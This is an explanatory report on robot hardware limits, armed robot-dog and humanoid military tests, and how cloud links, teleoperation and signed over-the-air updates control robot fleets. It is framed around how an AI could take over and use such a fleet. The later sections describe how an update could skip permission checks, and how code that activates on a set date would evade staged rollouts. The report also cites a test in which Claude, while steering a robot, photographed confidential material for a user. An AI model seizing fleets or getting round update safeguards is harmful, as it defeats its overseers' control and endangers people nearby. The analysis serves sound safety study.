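This calculation assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often are not. Poor lighting might spoil every step on one day and none on the next. In the extreme case, where a robot gets either every step right or every step wrong, a 90 per cent success rate per step would also mean 90 per cent for the whole job.

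Robots can also recover from mistakes. If a robot that succeeds at 90 per cent of steps detects each failure and can try once more with the same chance of success, it completes 99 per cent of steps and 90 per cent of ten-step jobs. Research robots have cleaned kitchens and bedrooms they had not seen before, in jobs lasting 10 to 15 minutes, which would be very difficult if every mistake ended the job.

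But some mistakes are permanent. Julian points out that people can undo an edit in a document, whereas a robot that knocks a cup off a table may be unable to retrieve it. If half of all failures are permanent, the single retry raises the success rate per step only to 94.5 per cent, and the robot finishes 57 per cent of ten-step jobs.

Developers are trying to reduce the failure rate. Generalist AI, a robotics company, says its GEN-1 model can begin to master simple tasks, and it expects each new generation to master more complex ones. It says earlier general models needed enormous sets of recordings of people steering robots to exceed 90 per cent reliability. If cheaper data can achieve the same, reliability could improve quickly. But the company has an obvious interest in this forecast, and its claim about GEN-1 covers only simple tasks.

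### The limits of the bodies

Hands are the weakest part of most robots. The standard robot hand is still a gripper with two parallel fingers, a design from the mid-1960s, and many warehouse robots use suction cups instead. In his 2025 essay on dexterity, Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work.

A sense of touch is even harder to build. Brooks describes an experiment by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she dropped matches and took about four times as long, though she could still see and feel forces in her muscles and the rest of her fingers. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. The new Atlas has touch sensors in its fingers and palm, but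 having some sensors is a long way from matching a human hand.

Current training methods make the most of what crude hands can do. Brooks quotes Benjie Holson, a colleague at his robot company, who estimates from videos that robots are accurate to within one to three centimetres. That is accurate enough to fold a towel, because the robot can pinch the cloth and look to check that it has hold of it. Holson's harder tests include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand, both of which an eight-year-old can do.

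Balance has improved faster. IDC saw significant technical advances at Beijing's 2026 half marathon for humanoids compared with the year before. Falls near people remain a problem. Brooks explains that today's humanoids balance by using powerful motors to put a lot of energy into their stiff legs. When a robot recovers from a stumble, its legs push against the ground and absorb the excess energy, but if it falls, they can swing freely and hit anyone within reach.

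This danger grows quickly with size. A robot twice as tall as another of the same shape weighs eight times as much, so Brooks estimates that it needs eight times the energy to move in the same way. If it topples, it hits the ground with 16 times the energy, because the heavier body also falls twice as far. He advises people to stay three metres away from any full-size robot that is walking, and expects regulators to keep such robots out of areas with people until someone designs a safer kind.

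A commenter on the essay, who appears to work for Agility, replied that factories already fence off other industrial robots, and said two years was a conservative estimate for when a humanoid could safely leave its enclosure. Brooks was unconvinced. Whether humanoids can leave their enclosures affects an AI's physical reach as well as workers' safety, because a humanoid behind a fence can't open doors or climb stairs elsewhere in the building, however capable its body is.

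Battery life limits how much of a fleet can work at once. If a G1 runs for two hours and then charges for two, a job that needs 100 robots at all times requires a fleet of 200. Atlas loses less time because it changes its own battery, but under heavy lifting it must do this every two hours, or 12 times a day, with a charged pack ready each time. Julian notes that batteries are becoming cheaper and holding more energy, so this limit should ease gradually.

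The durability of humanoids over years of hard use is much less certain. A robot that grips something every ten seconds for 16 hours a day closes its hand about two million times a year, so the working life of its fingers matters a great deal. More than two-thirds of the world's humanoids shipped in 2026, and many of those are used in laboratories or stage shows. Few can have worked in factories long enough to show which parts wear out and how often. Humanoids also still depend on people for repairs.

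### Can general AI models operate robots?

An AI would have more ways to use robots if it could work with machines it hadn't been trained to control. The AI company Anthropic tested this with a robot dog in August 2025. It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams and let only one team use its general-purpose model, Claude (*Project Fetch*, 2025). Each team had to make the robot bring back a beach ball, first with the manufacturer's handheld controller and then with steering software the team wrote itself. Finally, the teams tried to make the robot fetch the ball on its own.

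The team with Claude finished seven of the eight tasks and the other team finished six. On the tasks both completed, the Claude team took about half as long. Its biggest advantage was in connecting a laptop to the robot and reading its sensors. The other team ruled out the easiest method because of false information online, and was stuck until the organisers offered a hint. Neither team got the robot to fetch the ball by itself.

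The team using Claude still made simple mistakes. It told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser had to grab the robot and switch it off. The experiment involved only two teams and a single day of tests, so it is weak evidence of how much AI helps in general.

The follow-up, *Project Fetch: Phase two* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026), gives clearer evidence of progress. It repeated most of the tasks with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, working without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. On the four tasks that both human teams had completed, the model took under ten minutes on average over three trials. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes, and the team without it 361. The previous year's best Claude model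 had struggled even to connect to the robot on its own.

Anthropic had not specifically tried to improve its models at robotics between the two tests. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains to general progress in AI, which suggests that models built for writing software may keep getting better at robotics as a side effect.

Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. Its program got the robot behind the ball to knock it back, but then controlled the ball poorly. After some practice, people using the handheld controller had nudged the ball back by watching it drift off course and correcting their next move. The tests also left out low-level control, such as training the network that moves the legs.

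An AI may not need that low-level skill to use a robot that already knows how to walk. In the 2025 experiment, one member of the Claude team set up a program that let people tell the robot in ordinary language to walk forward, walk backward or do push-ups. A general model could give the same commands. It could send a robot dog down a corridor or have it stand in a doorway, even if the model could not control a robot well enough to pick up a match.

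General models do much worse when they have to control a robot's movements directly. The Physical AI Safety Institute reports that developers avoid using language models this way because the results are poor. It also describes a test by Sharrock and colleagues in which Claude, while steering a robot, photographed confidential material and gave it to the user. The institute contrasts this with Claude's refusal to reveal a user's secrets in text. Claude was following a request and had no plan of its own, but the test suggests safety training for conversation may not carry over to controlling a robot.

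### Are the bodies or the AI holding robots back?

Julian thinks robot hardware is becoming fairly mature and the main change is in how people program robots. For decades, engineers worked on basic problems such as building motors strong enough for walking. Then other industries made the parts cheap. Motors for electric skateboards and power drills turned out to work in robots with small changes, and cameras that once cost hundreds of dollars now cost two to five dollars. But each new job still needed a team of specialists to write software. Julian hopes businesses will instead be able to prepare a robot for a new job by collecting data for a week to a month.

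Brooks thinks better AI will not be enough, because the robots are collecting the wrong data. He argues that neural networks learned to recognise speech, label pictures and write text from huge numbers of examples after engineers had put the raw data into a form that kept what mattered. Speech systems, for example, built on decades of work by telephone engineers on which parts of a sound a listener needs. No comparable way exists to record touch, store it and play it back. Videos of hands show a robot how the fingers move but not how hard they press. Brooks concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from their first profitable use.

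Brooks's own history of AI gives a reason to doubt this. He recalls that researchers had long expected machines to need experience of the physical world before they could master language, but language models succeeded without it. A commenter on the essay asks whether enough video might make up for missing touch in the same way, but concedes that nothing like the internet's store of text exists for skilled hand movements. Another suggests that robots could use different sensors from ours. Brooks replies that he doesn't object to that idea, and that he is criticizing the plan to learn from ordinary video alone, which he attributes to Tesla and Figure. This makes his case stronger but narrower, since it might not apply to a company that adds good touch sensors.

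Julian and Brooks disagree more about causes than about timing. Julian thinks a robot that can assemble unfamiliar furniture from the manual may be 10 to 20 years away. Brooks expects plenty of robots within 15 years, but thinks they will have wheels and simple grippers and that people will call them humanoids anyway. The market is already moving partly toward the kind of robot Brooks describes. Galbot's two-armed S1, for example, rolls on wheels and handles heavy loads.

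Letting a skilled person steer a robot can help show whether its body or its AI is the obstacle. If the person succeeds where the AI fails, the body is good enough for that task. Project Fetch came close to such a test. People could make the robot dog bring the ball back using the controller, and an experienced roboticist later wrote a program that did it automatically, so the dog's body was not the obstacle. The evidence suggests that robot hands, however, are a limitation. Holson writes that people steering a robot can do little more with its fingers than open and close them, and get no good sense of force. The steering equipment may be partly responsible, but an AI that learns from recordings of these people learns the same clumsy movements.

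Each explanation is therefore probably right about a different kind of work. The AI is the main limit on walking, carrying and pushing, and the hands are the main limit on fine assembly, repair and care. Robots already in use could suddenly get better at the first kind of work, because a software update can give them better AI, perhaps overnight. Improving their fingers would be slower, because someone has to fit new parts to each robot or replace it.

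## What have armed robot dogs and military humanoids shown?

Soldiers in China and the United States have fired weapons from robot dogs at training targets, and some of the dogs were cheap commercial models. A person controlled the weapon in every case where reports identify the controller. Humanoids are further behind. Ukraine has tried two for carrying supplies and scouting, but no humanoid is known to have fired a weapon in a war.

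### The China–Cambodia exercise

The best-known demonstration took place in May 2024 during Golden Dragon, a 15-day exercise by Chinese and Cambodian troops. Global Times' *PLA's robot dogs demonstrate capabilities at China-Cambodia joint drills* (2024) describes two robot dogs in footage from the state broadcaster CCTV. One weighed 15 kg and scouted the streets of a mock town. The other weighed more than 50 kg, carried an assault rifle on its back and led an attack on a building where mock terrorists were hiding. CNN (2024) reports that a remote operator controlled the robot in the video. The research company Kharon identifies the robots as B1s, a commercial Unitree model.

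AFP's *China shows off robot 'dogs of war' in Cambodia drills* (2024), which covered the opening day, reports that the handlers let journalists see the armed dogs walk but not shoot. CNN and The Washington Times (2024) drew on official footage of later training. CNN calls the dog "rifle-firing", and The Washington Times reports that it fired at targets representing terrorists.

The dog therefore probably fired. But the evidence comes from Chinese state media, and none of these reports gives the distance, the number of shots or the number of hits. The Washington Times also reports that people blasted the door open before the dog went in, so it did not get inside by itself.

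### Robot dogs on China's western border

Kharon describes a Chinese army video from April 2025 in which a Unitree Go2 robot dog with a rifle on its back fires at a target and knocks it down while soldiers run alongside. The Go2 costs about $1,600, according to Reuters reporter Martina.

In July 2025, two armed Unitree dogs took part in a drill at a vocational college in Chongqing. One carried a rifle, and the other fired a rocket across a sports field and set the target on fire. Students and teachers had developed the demonstration with a military training team, which suggests that a commercial robot dog can be armed without an arms manufacturer.

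Younten (2026) argues in *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* that robot dogs are now an established part of China's Western Theatre Command, which faces India. Younten lists exercises by all four of the command's main ground formations between September 2024 and April 2026. In one drill, at over 4,300 metres, robot dogs scouted, cleared mines, took part in an armed attack and delivered medical supplies. In another, a robot dog carried a device that projects disorienting sound to drive people out of hiding.

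Younten's conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. The list has nine entries, one of which is a news report about plans, and one of the four formations appears only once. Younten acknowledges relying on Chinese state media and official army accounts. Such publicity cannot establish how many robots a unit owns or whether it uses them between exercises. Younten also cites a finding that many ordinary units lack the skill and confidence to use autonomous systems in the field.

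Younten also distinguishes modified Go2s from "Robot Wolves", four-legged robots that the Chinese army uses for combat. In a March 2025 drill, the Go2s handled supplies and scouting while the Robot Wolves carried rifles. If that division is typical, the army values commercial robot dogs mainly for unarmed work.

### American tests

The US Marine Corps has also armed a Unitree robot. In a September 2023 test in California, Marines fired an anti-tank rocket launcher from a robot dog by remote control (Bray, 2023, *Marines test emerging technologies at The Combat Center*). The aim was to let a Marine stay behind cover while the weapon moved closer to its target. The War Zone's *Marines Test Fire Robot Dog Armed With Rocket Launcher* identified the robot as a Unitree Go1, which anyone could buy online for $2,700 to $3,500. The launcher fired a small training rocket while the dog stood still between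 sandbags. The test showed that a cheap robot could carry the launcher and withstand the shot, but not that it could reach a tank and hit it.

Other American tests have used the Vision 60, a more capable robot dog from the US company Ghost Robotics. In May 2024 The War Zone reported that the Marines' special operations command had two robot dogs with rifles. According to The Decoder's *Rifle-carrying robot dogs first shown in 2021*, the gun system can supposedly identify targets itself, but a person has to give permission to fire.

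In 2023, the US Army was considering mounting an infantry rifle on the Vision 60 robot dog (Roaten, 2023). In August 2024, it took a rifle-armed Vision 60 to a live-fire exercise against drones at Fort Drum, New York. The War Zone's *Robot Dog With Gun Turret For Hunting Aerial Drones Being Tested* describes Army video in which people seem to control the gun with tablets.

The Army tested an armed Vision 60 again the next month, in Saudi Arabia. *Army Testing Robot Dogs Armed with Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rifles in Middle East* (2024), a Military.com article, now carries a correction stating that this was not an anti-drone test. The gun engaged several stationary targets on the ground, which are much easier to hit than a small aircraft in flight. The Army command that develops such systems had earlier told the site that its demonstrations do not necessarily lead to formal programmes.

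| Test | Robot | Weapon | Who controlled it | Did it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Marines, September 2023 | Unitree Go1 | rocket launcher | a Marine, remotely | yes, standing still |
| China and Cambodia, May 2024 | Unitree B1 | rifle | a remote operator | probably |
| US Army, New York, August 2024 | Vision 60 | rifle | people with tablets | not reported |
| US Army, Saudi Arabia, September 2024 | Vision 60 | rifle | not reported | yes, at stationary targets |
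| Chinese army video, April 2025 | Unitree Go2 | rifle | not reported | yes |
| Chongqing college, July 2025 | two Unitree dogs | rifle and rocket launcher | not reported | the rocket launcher did |

One American project has gone further than these tests, with a $6.5 million contract for 14 armed robot dogs, 28 weapon attachments and two years of support, according to HeliOps. The buyers planned live-fire training for October 2026. The programme's name, Controller-Operated Direct Action Quadruped, indicates that a person is meant to stay in control.

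The contract comes to about $460,000 per robot, nearly 300 times the price of a Go2. A mass-produced version would presumably cost less, since this is a small research contract that also covers weapons and maintenance. Even so, the price suggests that an army has to add a lot to a robot dog before it will rely on one as a weapon.

### Humanoids for war

The Phantom MK-1 is the only humanoid tested so far under combat conditions in Ukraine. Its maker, the San Francisco start-up Foundation Future Industries, sent two there in early 2026. The Next Web's *A startup with a bankrupt fintech CEO and a president's son* reports that they did support work and that each costs about $150,000.

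The trials exposed basic weaknesses. InternetUA's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) reports that robots in the field need stronger joints, longer battery life and the ability to get up by themselves after a fall. The MK-1 was also poorly protected against damp and dust. Foundation has designed a successor, the MK2, to fix some of these problems and plans to start production in early 2027. But the company ran short of cash in late October 2026 and paid its staff late.

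Foundation's reported $24 million from the Pentagon is for research, not a robot army. According to The Next Web, the contracts cover tests of whether humanoids could break into enemy positions, and Foundation inherited some of them by buying another company. Tangermann (2026) reports in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* that Foundation had rolled out only about ten robots, despite a 2026 production target of 10,000, and that the MK-1 did not appear ready to hold a gun.

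Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027* reports that Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, expected to begin testing weapons on the company's robots "as early as next year". It summarises his interview in Euronews' *When could humanoid robots go to war?* (2026). Headlines about humanoids going to war in 2027 go further than that prediction. Successful tests would bring the Phantom roughly to where the Marines' robot dog was in 2023, still a long way from regular combat.

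Foundation promises that a person will make the final decision on using force. The Next Web says this promise is in tension with the company's aim to rely less on remote operators. Foundation could do both if the robot walked by itself and a person authorised each shot, but the robot would then need a working radio link to fire.

A US Army programme funds technology for "militarized humanoid capabilities", according to WIRED. Ukraine is also paying for humanoid development. The Ministry of Defence's *Brave1 launches new grants for defense technology projects* lists humanoids among several technologies that will share more than 100 million hryvnias, or about $2.4 million. That sum would buy only 16 Phantoms even if humanoids got all of it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine is first country to fund combat humanoid robots* explains that developers can begin with simple machines and add functions later.

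Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has set a much faster timetable. He wants humanoid-like robots at the front within six months and an assault without infantry within a year, according to *Ukraine's former defense minister launches 'Manhattan Project' for killer robots* (Livingstone, 2026). Fedorov illustrated the plan with an AI-generated film of robots doing work too complicated for Ukraine's present machines. DW found that a widely shared film of armed Unitree humanoids at a shooting drill was also AI-generated.

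### Are wheels and drones better?

Ukraine's purchases suggest that wheeled and tracked robots are much better value than humanoids. Euromaidan Press reports that Ukrainian forces had received 1,028 ground robots worth $11.7 million through one military marketplace by mid-2026. At about $11,400 each, 13 would cost about as much as one Phantom. The defence ministry approved 67 new models of ground robot in the first half of the year, and none walks on two legs.

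Wheeled and tracked vehicles do well at the front because they do not have to balance while crossing mud, rubble and shell craters. They are also simple to replace, which matters when the enemy destroys many of them. Aerial drones avoid the ground altogether and are easier to stay in contact with, because terrain, trees and buildings keep interrupting the signal to a ground robot. A robot that loses its link drops out of the mission.

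These machines may already have achieved Fedorov's aim on a small scale. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground robots had taken an enemy position without infantry or Ukrainian losses. But 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians are Surrendering to Robots* points out that he did not name the operation, and he made the claim in a speech promoting Ukraine as a leader in military robots.

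Pathak told Euronews that humanoids make sense only for missions that need precision, and that an AI intent on destroying humanity would be far more likely to use drones or nuclear weapons. He has an interest in reassuring people about his product, but his argument is reasonable if the aim is mass killing. An AI might still want robots for other purposes, such as holding a building or operating equipment inside it.

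The case for legs is strongest indoors, where stairs and narrow corridors stop many vehicles. Janes, a defence publication, quotes an anonymous source who says that armed wheeled and tracked robots "seem to be on a back burner" for American special forces, while armed robot dogs are being acquired. One source is weak evidence, but special forces often fight inside buildings, so the preference would make sense. The price comparison also counts much less against robot dogs. A Go2 costs about a seventh as much as the average ground robot in Ukraine's figures, though it is a small civilian machine not designed for combat.

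### The pledge not to arm robots

In 2022, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers promised in an open letter "not to weaponize our robots or enable others to do so", and to review customers' intended uses "when possible". The letter could discourage its signatories from selling armed models or supplying buyers who openly wanted a weapon. Unitree maintains that other parties made all the military modifications to its robots, according to ThreatBeat. If that is true, Unitree has kept its promise not to weaponize its robots, though not necessarily its promise not to enable others to do so.

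The second half of the promise is much harder to keep. When a Go1 with a rocket launcher appeared in Russia in 2022, Unitree told the South China Morning Post that it could not trace the robot, and blamed resellers. After the Cambodian exercise, Unitree's marketing manager, Duke Huang, said the company had learned of the video from the internet. *China's robotic dogs still a novelty to most* quotes him as saying "We can't control how buyers use the dog after they buy it".

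Reviewing customers may not help much when robots reach an army through an innocent-looking buyer. Kharon searched Chinese procurement records and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers hold licences for classified defence work. One recorded its purchase as for "weapon science and technology", which a careful review might have caught. Kharon could not establish how the army got the robots in its videos. Younten writes that Unitree confirmed supplying army units through universities, but this conflicts with the company's public statement that it does not sell to the military.

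Unitree might also be unable to speak freely. In March 2025, China restricted what people can publish about its military, and Austin Wang of RAND told Kharon that the company could not disclose details of the army's use of its robots without breaking the law. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Unitree is failing to control its customers or quietly cooperating with some of them.

A voluntary promise also has no effect on companies that reject its aim. Foundation began in 2024 with military work as part of its plan, and one of its founders has argued that sending robots to war in place of soldiers is a moral duty. A company that promises not to arm its robots can still take on unarmed military work, such as scouting for troops or carrying their ammunition.

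### What this means for civilian fleets

Civilian robots come unarmed, and a software update cannot add a gun. To arm 10,000 robots, somebody would have to obtain 10,000 weapons and fit each one by hand. That would take time and money, and involve many people who might refuse or raise the alarm. An AI that took over a fleet through the manufacturer's network could redirect the robots quickly, but the weapons would still have to come from elsewhere.

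A robot also needs much more than a mounted weapon to fight. None of the tests above shows a robot dog hitting a moving target while under fire. Robot dogs would also run out of ammunition quickly. Janes reports that the weapons being considered for the American robot dogs may hold five to ten rounds, after which a person would have to reload them. A humanoid might in principle reload a weapon or pick one up, but none has publicly done so in combat, and today's robot hands are poor at much simpler tasks.

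The human operators in these tests are a less secure safeguard than they appear. A remotely operated weapon fires when it receives a signal from its operator. If an AI or an intruder could send the same signal, the robot could fire without the operator's agreement, unless its designers had built in a separate check. The tests show what armies intend to do with these robots, but they were not designed to find out whether anyone else could take control of them.

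Ukraine's experience at the front is only a partial guide to what a civilian fleet could do. An AI that seized such a fleet could not choose wheels over legs, because it would have to use the robots people had already bought. Many of those would be in buildings with level floors and a good network connection, where mud and shell craters would matter little. But the robots would be as vulnerable as any others to gunfire from police or soldiers, and most owners do not pay for machines that can survive it.

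Military uses that don't involve weapons may therefore be more relevant to civilian fleets than the shooting demonstrations. Younten reports that in a Chinese exercise in January 2025, B1-class robots carried 25 to 40 kg over terrain that vehicles could not cross. American bases use robot dogs to patrol their perimeters, and the Phantoms in Ukraine mapped the insides of buildings. Some civilian robots could do similar work without modification, so a fleet could be useful to people who already had weapons long before it could win a fight by itself.

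## How do cloud links, remote access and software updates control a whole fleet?

In the military tests, people controlled robots one at a time. A civilian maker can reach thousands of robots at once, because they connect to its servers for AI models, owners' instructions and new software. Software updates give the most complete control, since they can replace almost any program on the robot, including those that limit what can be done through the other connections. The robot's own computer keeps it upright, so a remote controller only has to decide where it goes and what it does there.

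### What runs on the robot and what runs elsewhere

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers of software in the company's humanoid. The bottom layer is a small neural network that keeps the robot balanced by sending commands to the motors 1,000 times a second. It uses joint positions and body motion, but not camera images. The middle layer turns images, touch readings and joint positions into a target for every joint, 200 times a second. The top layer interprets the scene and the user's words and sets goals, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it, but does not plan footsteps.

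According to Figure's *Helix*, the top layer of the company's earlier system also ran on the robot and updated its output seven to nine times a second. Google DeepMind divided the work differently in the model that *Gemini Robotics* (2025) introduced. The larger part ran in a data centre and answered each query in under 160 milliseconds. A smaller part on the robot then turned the answers into short series of movements. The whole process, from camera image to movements, took about 250 milliseconds.

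A quarter of a second is fast enough for choosing the next movement but too slow for balance. Figure's bottom layer sends 250 commands in that time. Suppose the robot were a stiff pole with its weight one metre above the ground. Once it starts to topple, its lean grows in proportion to e^(t/0.32), where t is the time in seconds and 0.32 is √(1/9.8), the square root of height divided by gravitational acceleration. The lean roughly doubles in a quarter of a second and grows more than twentyfold in a second. A remote controller might just cope with a steady quarter-second delay, but the robot would fall if the network stalled for a second.

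A robot can work with much longer delays in receiving its goals. In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes with 61 actions, or about one every four seconds. If a planner in a distant data centre added a quarter of a second to each action, the job would take only about 15 seconds longer.

Researchers are also training robots to cope with late instructions. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a design that keeps the large planning model in the cloud and puts a fast vision system and movement controller on the robot. In training, the controller receives some plans based on current images and others based on images out of date by a random amount, and it is penalised for errors in both cases. It learns to combine an old plan with a current view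 of the scene, so it doesn't have to wait for the cloud.

A remote party can therefore set a robot's goals or replace the software in any of its layers. To change how the robot balances, that party would send it a new neural network instead of steering it. Figure's balance network has 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. At four bytes each, they take up 40 megabytes, which a 10-megabit-per-second connection could deliver in about half a minute.

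### The channels into a fleet

A control channel is any link through which someone outside can change a robot's behaviour. The table shows the usual arrangement, though products differ. It also includes telemetry, the data that robots send back about their state and surroundings, because anyone directing a fleet would need to know where the robots are.

| Channel | What it can change | Robots reached at once | Who has access | If the link fails |
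|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | nothing directly | whole fleet | maker, sometimes the business using the robots | robot carries on unobserved |
| AI model in the cloud | goals, sometimes movements | every robot that uses the model | company running the model | robot stops, or continues briefly on its last plan |
| Owner's account and app | chores, schedules, permissions, sometimes direct steering | one owner's robots | owner and the maker's account staff | robot follows its last schedule if its AI is on board |
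| Fleet-management software | jobs, routes, permitted areas | one site, one customer or the whole fleet | business using the robots and the software supplier | robot finishes or pauses its job |
| Teleoperation | every movement | about one per operator | maker's staff or the owner | robot should stop in a stable position |
| Over-the-air update | almost all software, including safety limits | whole fleet | staff who approve releases and control the signing key | robot keeps its old software |

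A single product can have most of these channels. NEO, a home humanoid from the Californian company 1X, connects by wifi, Bluetooth and 5G. According to 1X's *NEO*, owners can set chores in an app, monitor the robot, or steer it from anywhere with a phone and a virtual-reality headset. Businesses need to watch several robots at once. According to *1X Teleoperated Home Robot Service*, by the investment-research firm Sacra, staff can supervise 1X's older EVE security robots from a web page, with live all-round video and direct control.

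An owner's account should reach only that owner's robots, but the maker's servers must enforce this limit. In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal found that the Chinese company DJI had not enforced it. He wanted to steer his new DJI vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller, and used an AI coding assistant to work out how the machine communicated with DJI's servers (Lichtenberg, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, 2026). He gained access to almost 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, including their live cameras and microphones, according to TechCentral.ie's *Software engineer creates international security incident over vacuum cleaner controller* (2026).

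The drone news site DroneXL (2026) reports that the fault was in the central server, which passed the vacuums' messages on to subscribed users. Azdoufal logged in with the digital key for his own vacuum, and the server failed to check which machines that key covered. One valid login therefore gave him access to the whole system, so he didn't have to break into each vacuum separately.

Each vacuum sent a report every three seconds, including its serial number and the rooms it was cleaning, according to an article in The Verge quoted by exde601e (2026). For 7,000 vacuums, that comes to about 2,300 reports a second. The demonstration in the quoted passage shows the vacuums only sending reports, although The Verge's reporter wrote that they began treating Azdoufal "like their boss". The case is therefore better evidence that one account could monitor a fleet than that it could control thousands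 of machines at once.

DJI fixed the main fault with updates on 8 and 10 February that needed no action from owners. At least one other flaw was still unfixed on 17 February. DJI used the update channel to protect thousands of homes within days, but anyone who controlled it could have changed the same machines for the worse just as quickly.

An update can also remove restrictions on the other channels. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, 1X's staff can steer a NEO only when its owner requests it, and lights on the robot show when staff have permission. If ordinary software checks the permission and controls the lights, a new version could skip the check and leave the lights off. A switch that physically disconnected the motors would still work after any update.

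### How one update reaches every robot

An update begins when an engineer changes code or a training run produces a new version of an AI model. Typically a colleague reviews the change, and a build server assembles the package. The maker then tests it in simulation and on robots in its laboratory.

Next, the maker signs the package. A program condenses the package into a short number called a hash, which would almost certainly change if anyone altered the package. The program then uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Every robot stores a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. When the package arrives, the robot computes its hash and uses the public key to check the signature against it. If the signature is valid, the robot installs the package and restarts, preferably while docked.

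The signature proves that the package passed through the maker's signing system unaltered, but not that the software is safe. If every robot trusts the same key, anyone who can use that key and the maker's delivery servers can decide what runs on the whole fleet. An intruder on the build server may not need the key, because the maker would unknowingly sign the altered package. Control over releases is just as concentrated if one manager's approval is enough to start the delivery.

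Careful makers release software in stages, so that a faulty update reaches only a few machines at first. Suppose a maker updates 10 robots on the first day, 100 more on the second, 1,000 more on the third and 10,000 more on the fourth. If the update makes one robot in 20 fail within a day, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of the first ten will fail, and at least one of the next hundred almost certainly will. If it makes only one robot in 1,000 fail, there is about a one-in-three chance that the first 1,110 robots all work normally. The other 10,000 would then receive the update, and about ten of them would fail within a day.

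These stages offer little protection against software that works normally until a set date, because it would pass every stage and then activate on all the robots at once. The maker could catch it only by inspecting its contents, which is particularly hard when the change is hidden among the parameters of a neural network.

### The CrowdStrike update

In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of its customers' computers with one file. The company already released new versions of its software in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind (CrowdStrike, 2024). But it sent small files about new methods of attack by a separate, faster route, without staging them in the same way.

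According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the program supplied 20 values for checking, but a new file required a specific value in a 21st position. When the program tried to read that value, it tried to read memory outside its list. Because the program was running in the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they allowed any value in the 21st position, so the program never had to read it.

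CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gives the time stamp of the faulty update file as 04:09 UTC and that of the corrected version as 05:27. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million computers. That is under 1 per cent of all Windows machines, but about 170 times the number of working humanoids in the world.

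CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but the computers that had already crashed still needed repair, and Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand. The number of Windows machines connected to CrowdStrike did not return to about 99 per cent of its usual level until 29 July, ten days after the crash. A faulty robot update could take even longer to undo if someone had to visit each robot.

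CrowdStrike now releases the small files in stages too, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Robots depend on similar files, such as maps, speed limits and standing instructions for an AI model. Changing these files can change what a robot does even if its main software stays the same. If a maker sends them to every robot at once, releasing the main software in stages protects the fleet much less than it appears to.

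The crash is evidence of how quickly one supplier can disable machines with just a broken file. Directing robots is harder, because software that sends them to chosen places has to work in thousands of different buildings.

### Taxi fleets that stopped together

Driverless taxis are a closer parallel, because they move among people and share software and support staff. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads. Gioino (2026) reports in Fortune that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), which could mean a fault in the cars, the servers or the network. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reports that China then barred companies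 from adding driverless vehicles to their fleets.

In December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), by the American company Waymo, explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation before they proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

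A small remote staff can support a large fleet only when requests for help are spread out. Suppose 20 staff each handle one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour together. They can support 1,000 cars that each need help once an hour. If a blackout makes every car need help five times an hour, the queue grows by 3,800 requests each hour. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be an "operational management failure" of this kind rather than a fault in the cars' software.

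The network may have contributed too. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the blackout also disrupted mobile phone service, and warns about hundreds of taxis losing contact with remote staff during an earthquake or fire. Adding staff would shorten a queue but wouldn't help a car without a signal.

Waymo eventually ordered its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Koopman thought it should have suspended the service sooner. At either point, the company would have needed a channel that could reach all the cars, and it would be reckless to run such a fleet without one. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so staff might have to move them in a particular order. Someone who can see and command the whole fleet can do that much more easily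 than someone helping one car at a time.

A humanoid needs a more careful response to a lost link than a taxi does. A parked car is stable without power, but a humanoid that loses power mid-step falls over. Its designers must decide whether it should stand still, sit down or walk back to its charger when the link is lost. If that choice is stored in software, an update can change it.

### Human operators and AI operators

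1X's NEO shows how much human labour teleoperation takes. In October 2025, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, said that human operators would at first do a large share of the robot's chores, according to DroneXL (2025). 1X now says that NEO works by itself by default and owners can book a human expert for chores it doesn't know. The company promises that the robot will open doors, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day, according to The Robot Report. The first private deliveries should come by the end of 2026, and NEO should cost $20,000 or more to buy or about $500 a month to rent, according to OODA Loop's *1X NEO*.

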